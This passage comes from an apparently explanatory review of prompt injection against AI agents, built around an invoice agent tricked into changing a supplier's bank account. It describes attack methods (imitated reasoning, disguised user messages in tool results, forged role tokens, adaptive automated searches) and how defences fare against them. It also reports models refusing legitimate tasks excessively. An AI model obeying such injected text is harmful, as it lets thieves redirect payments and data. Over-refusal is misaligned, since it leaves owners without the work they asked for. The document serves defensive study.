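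This is a correlation, and some framings might be better attacks for a reason that also raises Userness. The team partly addressed this with a regression that controlled for the role each template declared. The coefficient on Userness was 6.01, so a ten-point rise went with about 1.8 times the odds of success (e^0.601). Userness therefore predicted success beyond what the declared role explained, but this doesn't prove that confusion about roles caused the theft.

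All 1,000 attempts also used gpt-oss-20b, which was unusually easy to hijack. In a separate test of six OpenAI models, it tried to send the file after 26% of ordinary injected commands, while the other five did so after 0 to 2%.

Another experiment gives better evidence of cause. Ye and colleagues tested an attack that adds text imitating the target model's reasoning, using 313 harmful requests that the six models otherwise almost always refused. The attack worked about 60% of the time on average, and an absurd argument in the imitated reasoning did nearly as well as a plausible one. When another language model rewrote the imitation in more normal prose but kept its argument, average success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the CoTness of the inserted text fell from 79% to 29%.

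The team deliberately changed the style and tried to hold the argument constant, so the result is good evidence that style made the attack work. But the experiment tested imitated reasoning in a chat. The method would not work for commands in an email, because users have no uniform style that a rewrite could remove. The team therefore varied the framing in the agent trials.

### Tags, position and other cues

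Ye and colleagues overstate their case when they write that, to the model, sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one. In their own results, changing the tag lowered Userness on gpt-oss-20b by 12 points, so the tag has some effect. Edelman and colleagues also describe probes of this design as an inconsistent tool for interpretation. They detected impersonated users much better with probes trained on whole mock conversations filled with random tokens.

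Edelman and colleagues asked newer models who had sent a particular piece of text. Some conversations had misleading content, and others had imitation markers around neutral text. Misleading content rarely fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. The team concluded that models differ in how much they rely on each cue, and that this may change with context.

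An attacker can use both cues together. On office tasks from AgentDojo, Edelman and colleagues compared how often a model carried out a malicious task when the user requested it and when the request came in a tool result disguised as a user message:

| Model | User makes the request | Disguised request in a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
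| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

The disguised request was about as effective as a real one on three of these four models. However, the attacker in this test could insert any text unfiltered, which some real tools would prevent.

The order of messages also matters. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models harmless conflicting instructions, such as requests from several sources to write field names in different ways. With its reasoning turned off, Qwen3-14B followed the later of two conflicting messages 89% of the time, and followed the user's instruction over the tool result's only 53% of the time. A tool result normally comes after the request that led to it, so on such a model the order favours whoever supplied the result's text. The gpt-oss models instead usually followed the developer's message when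 they acted.

A model may also follow the wrong source even when it has identified that source correctly. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between system and user instructions. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in only 10% of them, although its hidden states contained a readable signal about how to resolve the conflict. This complicates the claim by Ye and colleagues that the failure is one of perception, because a model that recognized the speaker better would not necessarily obey the right one.

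Models confuse the sources of text even when nobody is attacking them. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 models a pasted text to edit, followed on the next line by a casual remark from the user. The models worked the remark into the edited text in 8 to 67% of cases. One model added a user's comment about having barely slept to a technical question. Putting markers around the pasted text reduced these errors in 19 of the 20 models. The error rate fell from 19% to 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32% to 12% for GPT-5.6-sol.

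### Tool descriptions, memory and other agents

Outside text can also reach the model without arriving as a tool result. For example, if an outside company wrote a tool's description, the model reads that company's text on every run where the tool is available, whether or not it calls the tool.

Saving a text to memory can change its tag. In the experiments by Laddha and colleagues, saved notes came back as user messages with a line identifying them as notes. In that setup, if the agent saved a supplier's remark that arrived under a tool tag, the remark would return under a user tag.

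Agents also read messages from other agents. *PlanFlip* (2026) tested injections, including one disguised as a routine update from a coordinating agent, against agents that make plans for others. None of the injections contained the stock phrases of known attacks, and a keyword filter caught none of them.

Even a correct role tag indicates only that the text came through a tool, which reveals little about who wrote it. Text from the supplier, the company's own database or an unknown sender gets the same tag. To decide whether to change a bank account, the agent needs to know which of them the text came from and what that party is authorized to request.

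### Why not ignore every instruction in a tool result?

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that gives each instruction a level of authority. An early version of the specification, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required models by default to treat any instructions in tool outputs as information. This default is reasonable, but the model still has to decide which information to act on. For example, an invoice is a request for money, and an agent whose owner has asked it to pay invoices has to decide whether to pay that one.

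Many ordinary tasks require an agent to follow instructions in a document. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) examines agents that work from README files, which explain how to install and use software. An agent that refused to follow any instructions in a README could not do this job. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a service that requires a code it has sent to the user's inbox. They found that some models trained to resist injection would begin an authorised password change, then stop and ask the user for the code, even though the user had told them to finish the task alone.

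A model that ignores every instruction in tool results also ignores the helpful ones, but a benchmark without helpful instructions can't reveal this problem. Li and colleagues included helpful third-party instructions in AgentDyn because earlier benchmarks lacked them. *AlignSentinel* (2026), which describes a detector for injections, also uses examples of tool outputs with harmless instructions, alongside outputs with no instructions.

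A detector must then decide which instructions to allow. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor that works from written rules, allows instructions that are necessary for the user's task. It also treats content as benign if it comes from a source the user has named. For example, if the user asks the agent to read Alice's email, instructions in that email do not count as injections. This is sensible for many errands, but if the owner tells the invoice agent to deal with the supplier's latest email, the same rule appears to allow the change of bank account, even if a thief has taken over the supplier's mailbox.

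An attack may not be recognizable from its wording either. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* includes an attack that looks like a colleague's routine follow-up, with the harmful request among ordinary tasks. A forged notice of new bank details could match a real one word for word. A careful clerk would check by phoning the supplier, using the number already in the company's records rather than the one in the email.

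## Why does nothing in the hardware or the model enforce a line between instructions and data?

A clerk who phones the supplier relies on judgement, but engineers usually want a firmer safeguard. Several older systems also mixed instructions with data, and their designers eventually added mechanisms that determine, without interpreting the data, what may act as an instruction. An agent has no such mechanism for the text in its context window.

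### How older systems gained a line

In the 1960s, anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls, because the network carried its control signals on the same path as voices. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* recounts how John Draper found that a plastic whistle from a cereal box made the right tone. AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or try to keep them secret, but callers could imitate the new ones too. Signaling System 7, which became standard in the 1980s, fixed the problem by sending commands on a separate channel, so sounds on the voice line could no longer control the switch.

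Computers had a similar problem with memory, which holds both a program's code and its data as numbers. In a buffer overflow, an attacker supplies more input than a program has set aside room for, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. If the input contains machine code, the attacker may be able to make the processor run it.

Operating systems now divide memory into pages and record what a program may do with each one. Microsoft's *Data Execution Prevention* describes how Windows marks pages that hold a program's data as non-executable. If a program tries to run code from such a page, the processor raises an exception, and Windows ends the program unless it handles the exception. OpenBSD's *Introducing W^X* proposed write-xor-execute, a general rule that a page may be writable or executable, but not both, unless the program specifically asks. The operating system sets the permissions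 and the processor enforces them (OpenBSD talk, 2015).

Attackers found ways around this protection. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) mentions one of them, return-oriented programming, in which the attacker strings together pieces of code the program already has permission to run. The attacker's data never executes, but it determines what the program does. Much the same happens when an attacker's text leads an agent to misuse its own payment tool.

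Parameterised queries separate instructions from data in databases, which prevents SQL injection. When the invoice service looks up the supplier number printed on an invoice, it sends the database a command with a blank in it and the number separately. The database interprets the command before filling in the blank, so it can only compare the invoice's text with the supplier numbers on record. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C dates the peak of SQL injection to around 2010 and says it is now rare on websites.

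David C also cites the Memory Tagging Extension in ARM processors as enforcing the separation. With this extension, the processor compares a small tag on a block of memory with a tag on the pointer a program uses to reach it, and can stop the program when they differ. This catches many overflows, but the tags don't label anything as an instruction, so David C's statement that the extension "tags memory as to what its purpose is" is a loose description.

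In all of these mechanisms, the attacker's data does not determine how the system treats it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) makes this point about processors, which look up a page's permissions to decide whether its memory is executable, rather than guessing from the bytes.

### What a processor executes when a model runs

When a model runs, the processor's instructions are routines that multiply and add numbers. Everything else is data for those routines, including the owner's request to pay the invoices and the notice about a new bank account. Even the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, are data.

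So the company gains nothing by marking the notice non-executable, because it already is. If the agent changes the supplier's account, the processor has run only code that the programmers installed, and no page permission has failed. Page permissions control whether bytes can run as machine code, not which sentence the model follows.

Hardware could in principle carry finer labels. Suppose that every number computed from the notice had a tag saying "from outside". The tag would soon stop being useful, because a transformer combines information from different positions in its attention layers. Pant and colleagues write the combination at the position where the model produces its next output as a sum of two parts:

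new state = Σ αⱼWhⱼ (trusted positions) + Σ αⱼWhⱼ (untrusted positions)

Here hⱼ is the vector at position j, W is a matrix of learned numbers, and αⱼ is the weight the model gives that position. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) points out that standard attention calculates these weights from the vectors alone, with no separate term for where the text came from. The two parts add up to one vector, and later layers compute the tool call from it. An accurate tag for that vector would be "partly from outside", and the same tag would apply to everything the model wrote after opening its first email.

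Parameterised queries don't work for agents either, because a database only has to compare the supplier number, while the agent has to understand an invoice and sometimes act on what it says, as it did with the corrected one. The main contrast that the essay in Schneier on Security draws with the telephone network is that a language model is useful because its data affects what it does. The essay still predicts that someone will eventually find a way to separate data from instructions.

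For now, developers use delimiters and role labels to separate instructions from data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful engineering practices, but not a hard security boundary. It lists "non-executable data blocks" as a possible research direction. The aim is to let a model read untrusted content for information without that content changing its goals, permissions or rules for using tools.

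### What confidential computing protects

Newer hardware offers a stronger form of isolation. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 industry survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% of organisations were using it in production and another 57% were testing it.

The central component is a trusted execution environment (TEE), in which the hardware protects running code and its data from the rest of the machine, even the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs a cloud provider's virtual machines). Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the memory of the graphics processor, where large models usually run. A TEE also supports remote attestation, in which the hardware produces cryptographic evidence of which code is running. The company can check this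 evidence before handing over a credential.

This would be valuable if the company ran the invoice agent on rented servers, because a cloud operator who controls the hypervisor could otherwise read the owner's mail, the payment credential and the model's weights. Forough and colleagues describe that operator as the main adversary confidential computing is designed to defeat.

The sender of the bank notice is a much weaker adversary. The survey ranks this attacker last of four kinds, as an outsider who controls no privileged software and can only supply content and watch what happens. Yet the hardware protects least against this attacker. The survey lists robustness to malicious content among the things a TEE does not guarantee, along with preventing "unsafe but faithfully executed plans".

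Attestation lets the company confirm that the right model and software are running, but it doesn't help here because nothing is wrong with the code. The agent reads the notice and writes its tool call inside the protected environment. The hardware can help prevent the cloud operator from altering the call on its way out, but if the company's policy lets the agent update accounts, the thief's account number arrives as the model wrote it.

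A TEE can hide the owner's mail from the cloud operator, but it can't by itself stop the agent from forwarding that mail to a stranger. Similarly, a company can verify that a mail server is running the expected software, but the server can still deliver a hostile message. A TEE could also keep the operator from tampering with a separate program that checks the agent's tool calls, but that program, rather than the hardware, would enforce the line between instructions and data.

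### The inseparability theorem

The hardware can't separate instructions from data, and Pant and colleagues argue that, in the usual design, training can never teach the model to do so perfectly.

In one formal description, a system receives trusted instructions, s, and untrusted content, u, joined into one sequence of tokens. The same embedding function, E, turns each token in both parts into a vector. The word "pay" therefore starts as the same vector in the owner's request and in a stranger's email. A second function, f, takes the whole sequence of vectors and gives a probability for each possible action, including tool calls, refusals and writes to memory.

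The security property they want from this system is "semantic-faithful control". Write u ≡ u′ when two untrusted texts mean the same thing for the task. The property then requires, for every s, u and u′:

if u ≡ u′, then control(s, u) = control(s, u′)

where "control" stands for the model's probabilities for decisions such as whether to call a tool. An attacker should gain nothing by putting a request into an unusual encoding or adding a meaningless string to it.

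The argument begins with how well anyone could tell trusted text from untrusted text by looking at the model's vectors. Imagine a judge who sees one vector and has to guess its source, when half the vectors come from each. The best strategy is always to name the source that produces that vector more often. The judge then goes wrong only where the two distributions overlap, at a rate of

P = ½(1 − TV)

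TV is the total variation distance between the distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If TV = 0.98, then P = ½ × 0.02 = 0.01, so even the best possible judge would be wrong 1% of the time.

Some of those 100 errors wouldn't help an attacker, because the judge would be mistaking the owner's words for a stranger's. But an attacker would aim for the overlap rather than pick texts at random. Pant and colleagues give a version of the formula in which the attacker chooses the untrusted texts to make TV as small as possible. They expect the error to approach one half (pure guessing) as the attacker's resources grow, but say they have not proved this.

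Pant and colleagues then use the sum in the attention layer to show that untrusted text reaches the computation behind a tool call, as it does in any useful agent. Finally, they consider training, which covers only finitely many of the enormous number of equivalent wordings and encodings of a text. Correct behaviour on the ones it covers doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest. They conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared model can guarantee the property.

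### Does the proof show that models will fail?

The error formula is a standard result in statistics, and how much it implies here depends on whether the distributions overlap. For single tokens, they must overlap. Pant and colleagues compared four public collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages, using three tokenizers, and found that 61.5% to 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the prompts also occurred in the messages. Their frequency figures imply a TV between 0.45 and 0.48, so the best guess about whether a single token in isolation came from a prompt or a message would be wrong about 26 or 27% of the time.

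But by the time a model writes a tool call, the vector at each position also reflects the text before it, including the role tags. Pant and colleagues assume that these internal states still overlap between instructions and data. They argue that completely separate states would go against the idea of a shared space, which is a reason to expect overlap but doesn't prove it. The two-layer transformer described by Edelman and colleagues suggests that the states need not overlap. As long as reserved tokens stay out of tool results, TV could be 1 and the error zero.

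Pant and colleagues argue that role markers are ordinary tokens in the model's vocabulary, so an attacker can include them in the input. This works against software such as vLLM, but not against software that properly filters reserved tokens.

They also tried to measure the overlap in Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 texts of each kind. They averaged each text's internal states into one vector, then measured the distance between the two groups at five layers using maximum mean discrepancy. The distance rose from 0.61 at the first layer measured to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last. They take this as evidence that the groups never fully separate. However, two distributions can be close by this measure without overlapping, so these distances can't show whether the groups overlap. Ye and colleagues' role probes are better evidence that real models blur the sources, but they too describe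 particular models and don't show that every model must do this.

The proof has another weak point in its last lines. It shows that training on finitely many examples cannot guarantee the right behaviour on some new text, but then concludes that the property fails for that text, which does not follow. Testing an adding program on a thousand sums doesn't guarantee its next answer, but the program may still add correctly every time. The theorem as Pant and colleagues state it, that no such mechanism can guarantee the property, is more defensible than their summary that perfect prevention is impossible.

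Semantic-faithful control, which requires equivalent requests to always have the same effect, is also a poor measure of security against prompt injection. An agent that changes a supplier's account whenever any email asks for it, however the request is worded, satisfies the property but is insecure. An agent can also violate the property harmlessly, for example if it never obeys strangers but is very slightly more likely to search the mailbox when an invoice uses one phrase instead of another. A proof that models can't satisfy the property perfectly therefore doesn't by itself prove that attackers can take control of them.

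Pant and colleagues' own behavioural test doesn't close this gap. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B a system prompt for a financial service and five kinds of injection, and both models refused the harmful request every time. The injections changed the length, framing and cautions of some answers, but the team acknowledges that these changes are not strictly violations, since the models still refused. For real violations, they cite Zou and colleagues (2023), who found meaningless strings that turned refusals into compliance in several models. That is good evidence about those models, but it doesn't depend on the theorem.

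The theorem also leaves out several kinds of design altogether:

- models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, which interact only through a restricted interface
- models whose attention layers structurally prevent untrusted positions from feeding into control decisions
- systems in which a policy engine outside the model decides on tool calls, routing and writes to memory
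- models that attach a permanent source tag to each vector, which outside text can't write and no layer can change.

An exemption means only that this proof doesn't apply. A policy engine with bad rules can still approve a payment to a thief, and a model may ignore a source tag unless something enforces it.

### Two narrower results

Bhattarai and Vu of Los Alamos National Laboratory reach a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. Their theorem applies when trusted and untrusted text reach the model in a single stream and the system identifies commands using only the tokens and the model's internal computation. They argue that in any such system, some text has a nonzero probability of making the model treat untrusted content as a trusted instruction. The result also covers a second model used as a guard, if it was trained for that task and reads the same stream.

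The proof is only a sketch. Its argument is that the attacker can always imitate whatever the learned classifier detects, because both work with the same material. This is plausible for wording and style, but it omits the case in which software reliably keeps reserved tokens away from the attacker. A probability "above zero" is also a very weak result. A language model normally gives every possible next token some probability, so there is already a minute chance that the agent will change a bank account without any attack. The theorem doesn't distinguish an attack that works half the time from one that works once in a trillion attempts.

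Bhattarai and Vu claim only that training alone can't provide a deterministic guarantee. They don't claim that attackers will compromise every deployment or that training never helps. They want a guarantee because one successful attack may be enough to steal a credential, so an attack that works only 5% of the time still worries them. This is a reasonable standard for an agent that handles payments, and the argument supports it even if the theorem adds little.

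Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove something more precise about a smaller class of defences. They consider a wrapper that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it, and a score for how unsafe the model's response to a prompt would be. They show that a wrapper can't have all three of these properties:

- it is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites
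- it leaves every safe prompt unchanged
- it brings every prompt's score below the safety threshold.

A one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is its position, and the threshold is 0.5. The wrapper must leave every prompt below 0.5 unchanged, including those at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. If the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt's score is not below the threshold.

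Lean, a program that checks proofs, has verified the mathematics, but it is unclear how many real defences the theorem covers. In the same example, a wrapper that leaves everything under 0.5 alone and sends everything else to 0 succeeds completely. This wrapper isn't continuous because it jumps at 0.5, but a filter that blocks suspicious prompts makes the same kind of jump. Bhatt and colleagues give this counterexample and state that their results don't cover training, changes to the model's architecture, filters on its output or review by people.

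The theorem also requires a connected space, in which one prompt can change gradually into another, but real prompts are strings of separate tokens. Bhatt and colleagues respond by fitting a continuous surface through observed prompts and by proving a separate result for finite sets. In a finite set, a wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all the others safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. They note that this merging is how such a defence works, not a failure. A complete wrapper is therefore mathematically possible for actual text, but it is hard to recognise the unsafe prompts, a problem the theorem does not address.

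Their experiments fit this reading. They scored prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid and found 66 of the 82 filled cells unsafe. Under a smooth defence built to meet the theorem's conditions, the theorem predicted that at least 3 cells would stay unsafe, and 68 did. A cruder defence, which could move a prompt as many as eight cells at once, left none unsafe. The theorem did not apply to GPT-5-Mini, because no prompt scored above the 0.50 threshold. The grid varied how indirectly a prompt asked for unsafe content and how much it appealed to authority, so these tests concern harmful requests, not instructions hidden in an agent's email.

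### Would a perfect line be enough?

Even a model that never followed instructions from tool results might act on a notice that merely stated a supplier's new bank details. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should act on that email depends on whether the approval is real.

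Their argument starts with two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the claim is true and acting on it is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has made it up. Since the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability. An agent that accepts 90% of genuine notices will also accept 90% of indistinguishable forgeries, and if it becomes more suspicious, it will reject genuine notices as often as those forgeries.

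This argument assumes nothing about embeddings or attention and would also apply to a human clerk, but it does require the two situations to be indistinguishable. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that whether such pairs exist in a given deployment depends on what the agent can verify. The genuine and forged notices would still look the same if they were labelled as data, but the clerk could usually tell them apart by making a phone call.

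## Can training or a redesigned model draw that line?

A model could still keep instructions and data apart well enough for many jobs, even if no proof guarantees it. Researchers have trained models to give some sources more authority than others, marked which text in the input comes from outside, and redesigned models so that instructions and data have different internal representations.

### Training a model to rank its sources

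Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI set out the first approach in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked the developer's system message highest, followed by the user's messages, the model's earlier output and tool results. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher-ranked ones and ignore it if it conflicts with them.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo on generated examples to follow higher-ranked instructions when lower-ranked ones conflict with them. For conflicting instructions, the researchers added an unwanted instruction to an ordinary task and trained the model to answer as if it weren't there. If the owner asks for the total on an invoice, and the invoice also asks for a copy of the supplier list, the correct answer is just the total. For instructions that agree, they split one request across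 messages of different rank and trained the model to carry out the whole request. They treated every instruction in a tool result as a conflict. The trained model resisted more attacks, including some types that they had left out of the training.

Some later methods give untrusted text a separate role. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Meta-SecAlign, which two of its authors had helped develop. Meta-SecAlign puts outside text in messages with the role "input" and trains the model on pairs of responses to the same input, which contains an injected instruction. One response follows the user's instruction and the other follows the injected one. Training makes the first more likely relative to the second. Meta-SecAlign's developers reported that 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded.

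### Marking the data

Developers who can't retrain a model can still change its input. In spotlighting, which Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in 2024, the software marks outside text, and developers use the system prompt to tell the model not to follow instructions in marked text. The software can put delimiters at the start and end of the text, insert a special character between words, or encode the whole text for the model to decode as it reads. With the special character or the encoding, every part of a supplier's email is marked as outside text, so the model doesn't have to keep track of where the email began. But the rule about marked text is one more instruction in the context window, and the model might not follow it.

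Another option is to train the marks and leave the rest of the model unchanged. *LTBD* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), short for learnable trust-boundary delimiters, adds four tokens to a model's vocabulary to mark the beginning and end of the trusted instruction and of the outside data. Training changes only the vectors of those four tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 16,384 numbers (4,096 per token) in a model with eight billion. The training target is the answer the original model gives when there is no attack. On attacked examples, training also makes that answer more likely relative to the one the original model gives under attack.

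On Llama 3.1 8B, the delimiters reduced attack success from 75% to 2% on SEP, a benchmark in which the data for a task contains a hidden extra instruction. Across four models, the rate was 0% on one benchmark and below 0.2% on another, but between 2% and 13% on a third. In a version with simpler training, placing all four tokens at the front of the input instead of at the boundaries raised attack success on SEP from 3% to 34%.

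Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the design and forges the delimiters, and the highest success rate was 0.48%. However, this attacker used five fixed patterns, all included in the training data, so the result is a poor guide to how well the defense would handle a new pattern. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the benchmarks tested their written answers rather than agents with tools.

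### Different vectors for instructions and data

With delimiters, a word still starts as the same vector whoever wrote it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues changed this with instructional segment embedding (2025). The model learns one extra vector for each kind of source, and the software adds it to the vector of every token from that source:

input vector = vector for the token + vector for its source

The software knows which text came from a tool, so an attacker can't choose the source vector by typing something.

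ASIDE, which Zverev and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this without any extra learned numbers. It rotates the vector of every data token by 90 degrees. In two dimensions, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). Real token vectors have thousands of dimensions, which ASIDE rotates in pairs. The model then needs further training to read rotated text. Zverev and colleagues found that ASIDE improved the separation of instructions from data, even though their training included no examples of attacks.

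With these designs, the model doesn't have to look back to the start of a message to find its source, as it does with role tags, because each token enters the model with that information. This may help with role confusion, the tendency of models to infer the speaker from style. But nothing guarantees that later layers will use the information or even keep it. Kariyappa and Suh (2025) tried to reduce this problem by adding the source signal again at every layer. The model still learns from examples what to do with the signal, so these designs lack the unchangeable source tag that Pant and colleagues exempt from their impossibility result.

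### What adaptive attackers achieved

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the designers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In each of their automated attacks, a program proposed candidates, scored how close each came to the goal, and used the best ones to propose more. One version trained the program by reinforcement learning, another used a language model to rewrite the candidates, and a third calculated changes from the target model's gradients. The team also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

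AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against spotlighting and a similar method, prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model focused on it. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against Meta-SecAlign, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. (Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as marking the trusted text, whereas Hines and colleagues mark the untrusted text.) The 12 defences tested didn't include segment embeddings or ASIDE.

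Nasr and colleagues give two main reasons why the earlier tests were misleading. Many designers had reused public collections of attacks written against older models. A designer can look at such a collection while building a defence, or train on similar examples, and the defence may then recognise those attacks without having learned anything more general. Other designers used generic automated attacks, but ran them on a small budget and didn't adjust them to the defence.

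MELON, one of the 12, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. A search given no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. When the attackers gave the search a description of the defence, it found injections that stayed inactive in the second run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

The attackers had plenty of computing power and many attempts, and against the detectors they could see a confidence score after each try. Someone who emails an invoice to a company normally gets none of this help, so a defender might object that the test was unrealistic. The team gives the usual answer in computer security, that designers should assume the attacker knows the design, because designs leak and attackers can practise elsewhere. This seems right for a company that uses a widely available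 model, because the attacker can rent the same model, build a rough copy of the invoice agent and practise on it for a week. A private model with an unusual set of tools would be harder to copy.

The 96% is the share of test cases in which at least one of many attempts worked (up to 800 each, according to Chen and colleagues), so a single email had a much lower chance of success.

The 2026 version of the study added newer models, and the search succeeded in 100% of cases against Gemini 3 Pro and 86% against GPT-5.2. Other researchers ran a similar search against two tools that clean outside text before the model reads it, and succeeded 93% of the time against PromptArmor and 83% against DataFilter.

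### Training against stronger attacks

SecPO is the most successful published attempt to repair this kind of training. Chen and colleagues found that Meta-SecAlign was trained on weak attacks from a fixed template, and that its training objective partly held the model to its old, insecure behaviour.

Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method. For each pair of responses, good and bad, it calculates a margin:

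m = β × [log(p(good) / p(bad)) − log(q(good) / q(bad))]

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to a response when it reads the attacked input, q is the probability from the original model, and β is a constant, 0.1 in these experiments. Including the original model is meant to keep training from ruining the model's other abilities. The pair pushes the model towards the good response with a strength of σ(−m), which shrinks as the margin m grows. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

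DPO calculates q on the attacked input, where the original model often obeys the attacker. SecPO calculates q on the same input without the attack, so the anchor becomes the original model's normal behaviour.

For example, suppose that, on the logarithmic scale in the formula, the original model favors the bad response by 20 when the attack is present and the good response by 40 when it is absent. Training has so far brought the new model to favor the good response by 30 under attack. With DPO, the margin is 0.1 × (30 + 20) = 5, and the push is σ(−5), or about 0.007. With SecPO, the margin is 0.1 × (30 − 40) = −1, and the push is σ(1), or about 0.73. The push is still large with SecPO because the new model under attack doesn't yet favor the good response as strongly as the original model did without the attack.

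The team also replaced the template attacks with stronger ones. For each training example, one language model proposed eight injections in each of 30 rounds, and another scored how well they worked on the current version of the model being trained. The team then trained the model on the best of the 240 injections. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for Llama 3.1 8B. To save money, the team reused the stored injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B.

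Both changes helped. On SEP, with up to 800 attempts per example, a search like the one in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded against 93.7% of examples for Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign, 60.9% after training on the stronger attacks, and 13.3% with the new objective as well. The training data contained no agents or tools, but the improvement carried over to agents. The next table gives the team's results on AgentDojo, where an attack counts as successful if any of up to 800 attempts made the agent call the attacker's tool:

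| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Cases with a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, no training against injection | 89.7% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign | 87.6% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO and stronger attacks | 90.7% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.8% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.9% | 90.0% |

This is a large improvement, and the model still completed 71.7% of the tasks in AgentDyn, the same share as before the training. Those tasks require an agent to change its plan as it reads. In Li and colleagues' tests, models using CaMeL, which holds an agent to a fixed program, could not complete any of them.

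The attacks covered only 80 cases, so 8.8% is seven cases and 11.3% is nine, too small a difference to rank SecPO above GPT-5.5. The Qwen agents also had the user's request repeated to them, as in prompt sandwiching, though this clearly did little for the version without training. A more serious limitation is that the attacker was an automated search, and people might well find ways into the SecPO model that it missed. When Nasr and colleagues compared their own automated search with human participants on a selection of cases, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants, taken together, succeeded every time.

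Most of the attacks that still worked presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. The team also ran 1,838 of the fixed attacks on agents in a collection called DTaP-Bench, and 140 (7.6%) succeeded. In 75 of those, the agent also finished the user's task, so its owner would see the invoices paid and might not notice anything else. Successful attacks in the AgentDojo search cost an average of $34.90 to find, which is little for someone trying to redirect a supplier's payments.

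### Who supplies the labels?

SecPO assumes that the software has already labeled every part of the agent's input as trusted or untrusted. Chen and colleagues define prompt injection to exclude cases where the agent has to work out the label from context. They think the right label is clear in most real cases, and list an email from someone you know as trusted and a random email as untrusted.

The invoice agent shows how much the training depends on this assumption. If the software labels a real supplier's emails as trusted, the training doesn't protect against a thief who has taken over the mailbox. If it labels them as untrusted, the agent should disregard instructions in them, perhaps including a reasonable request to replace an invoice that had the wrong total.

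The researchers trained the model to ignore injected instructions. Many office jobs instead need a model that follows an instruction in outside text only when the user's request allows it. The researchers consider this second goal unsolved and warn that an instruction can look relevant to a task without the user having authorised it.

SecPO also relies on the software to stop outside text from escaping its role, which some software fails to do. Zhan and colleagues found that vLLM turned typed markers into real reserved tokens.

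A model can also refuse too many legitimate tasks. Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks, against 83.3% for GPT-5.5, and Chen and colleagues found that excessive refusals were a large part of the reason. An agent that refuses legitimate work may be safe from strangers, but its owner will be tempted to switch the protection off.

### Figures from system cards

AI companies now report results from some injection tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. The figures here predate the current Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. They come from different tests, so a lower number from one company doesn't mean its model is safer than another's.

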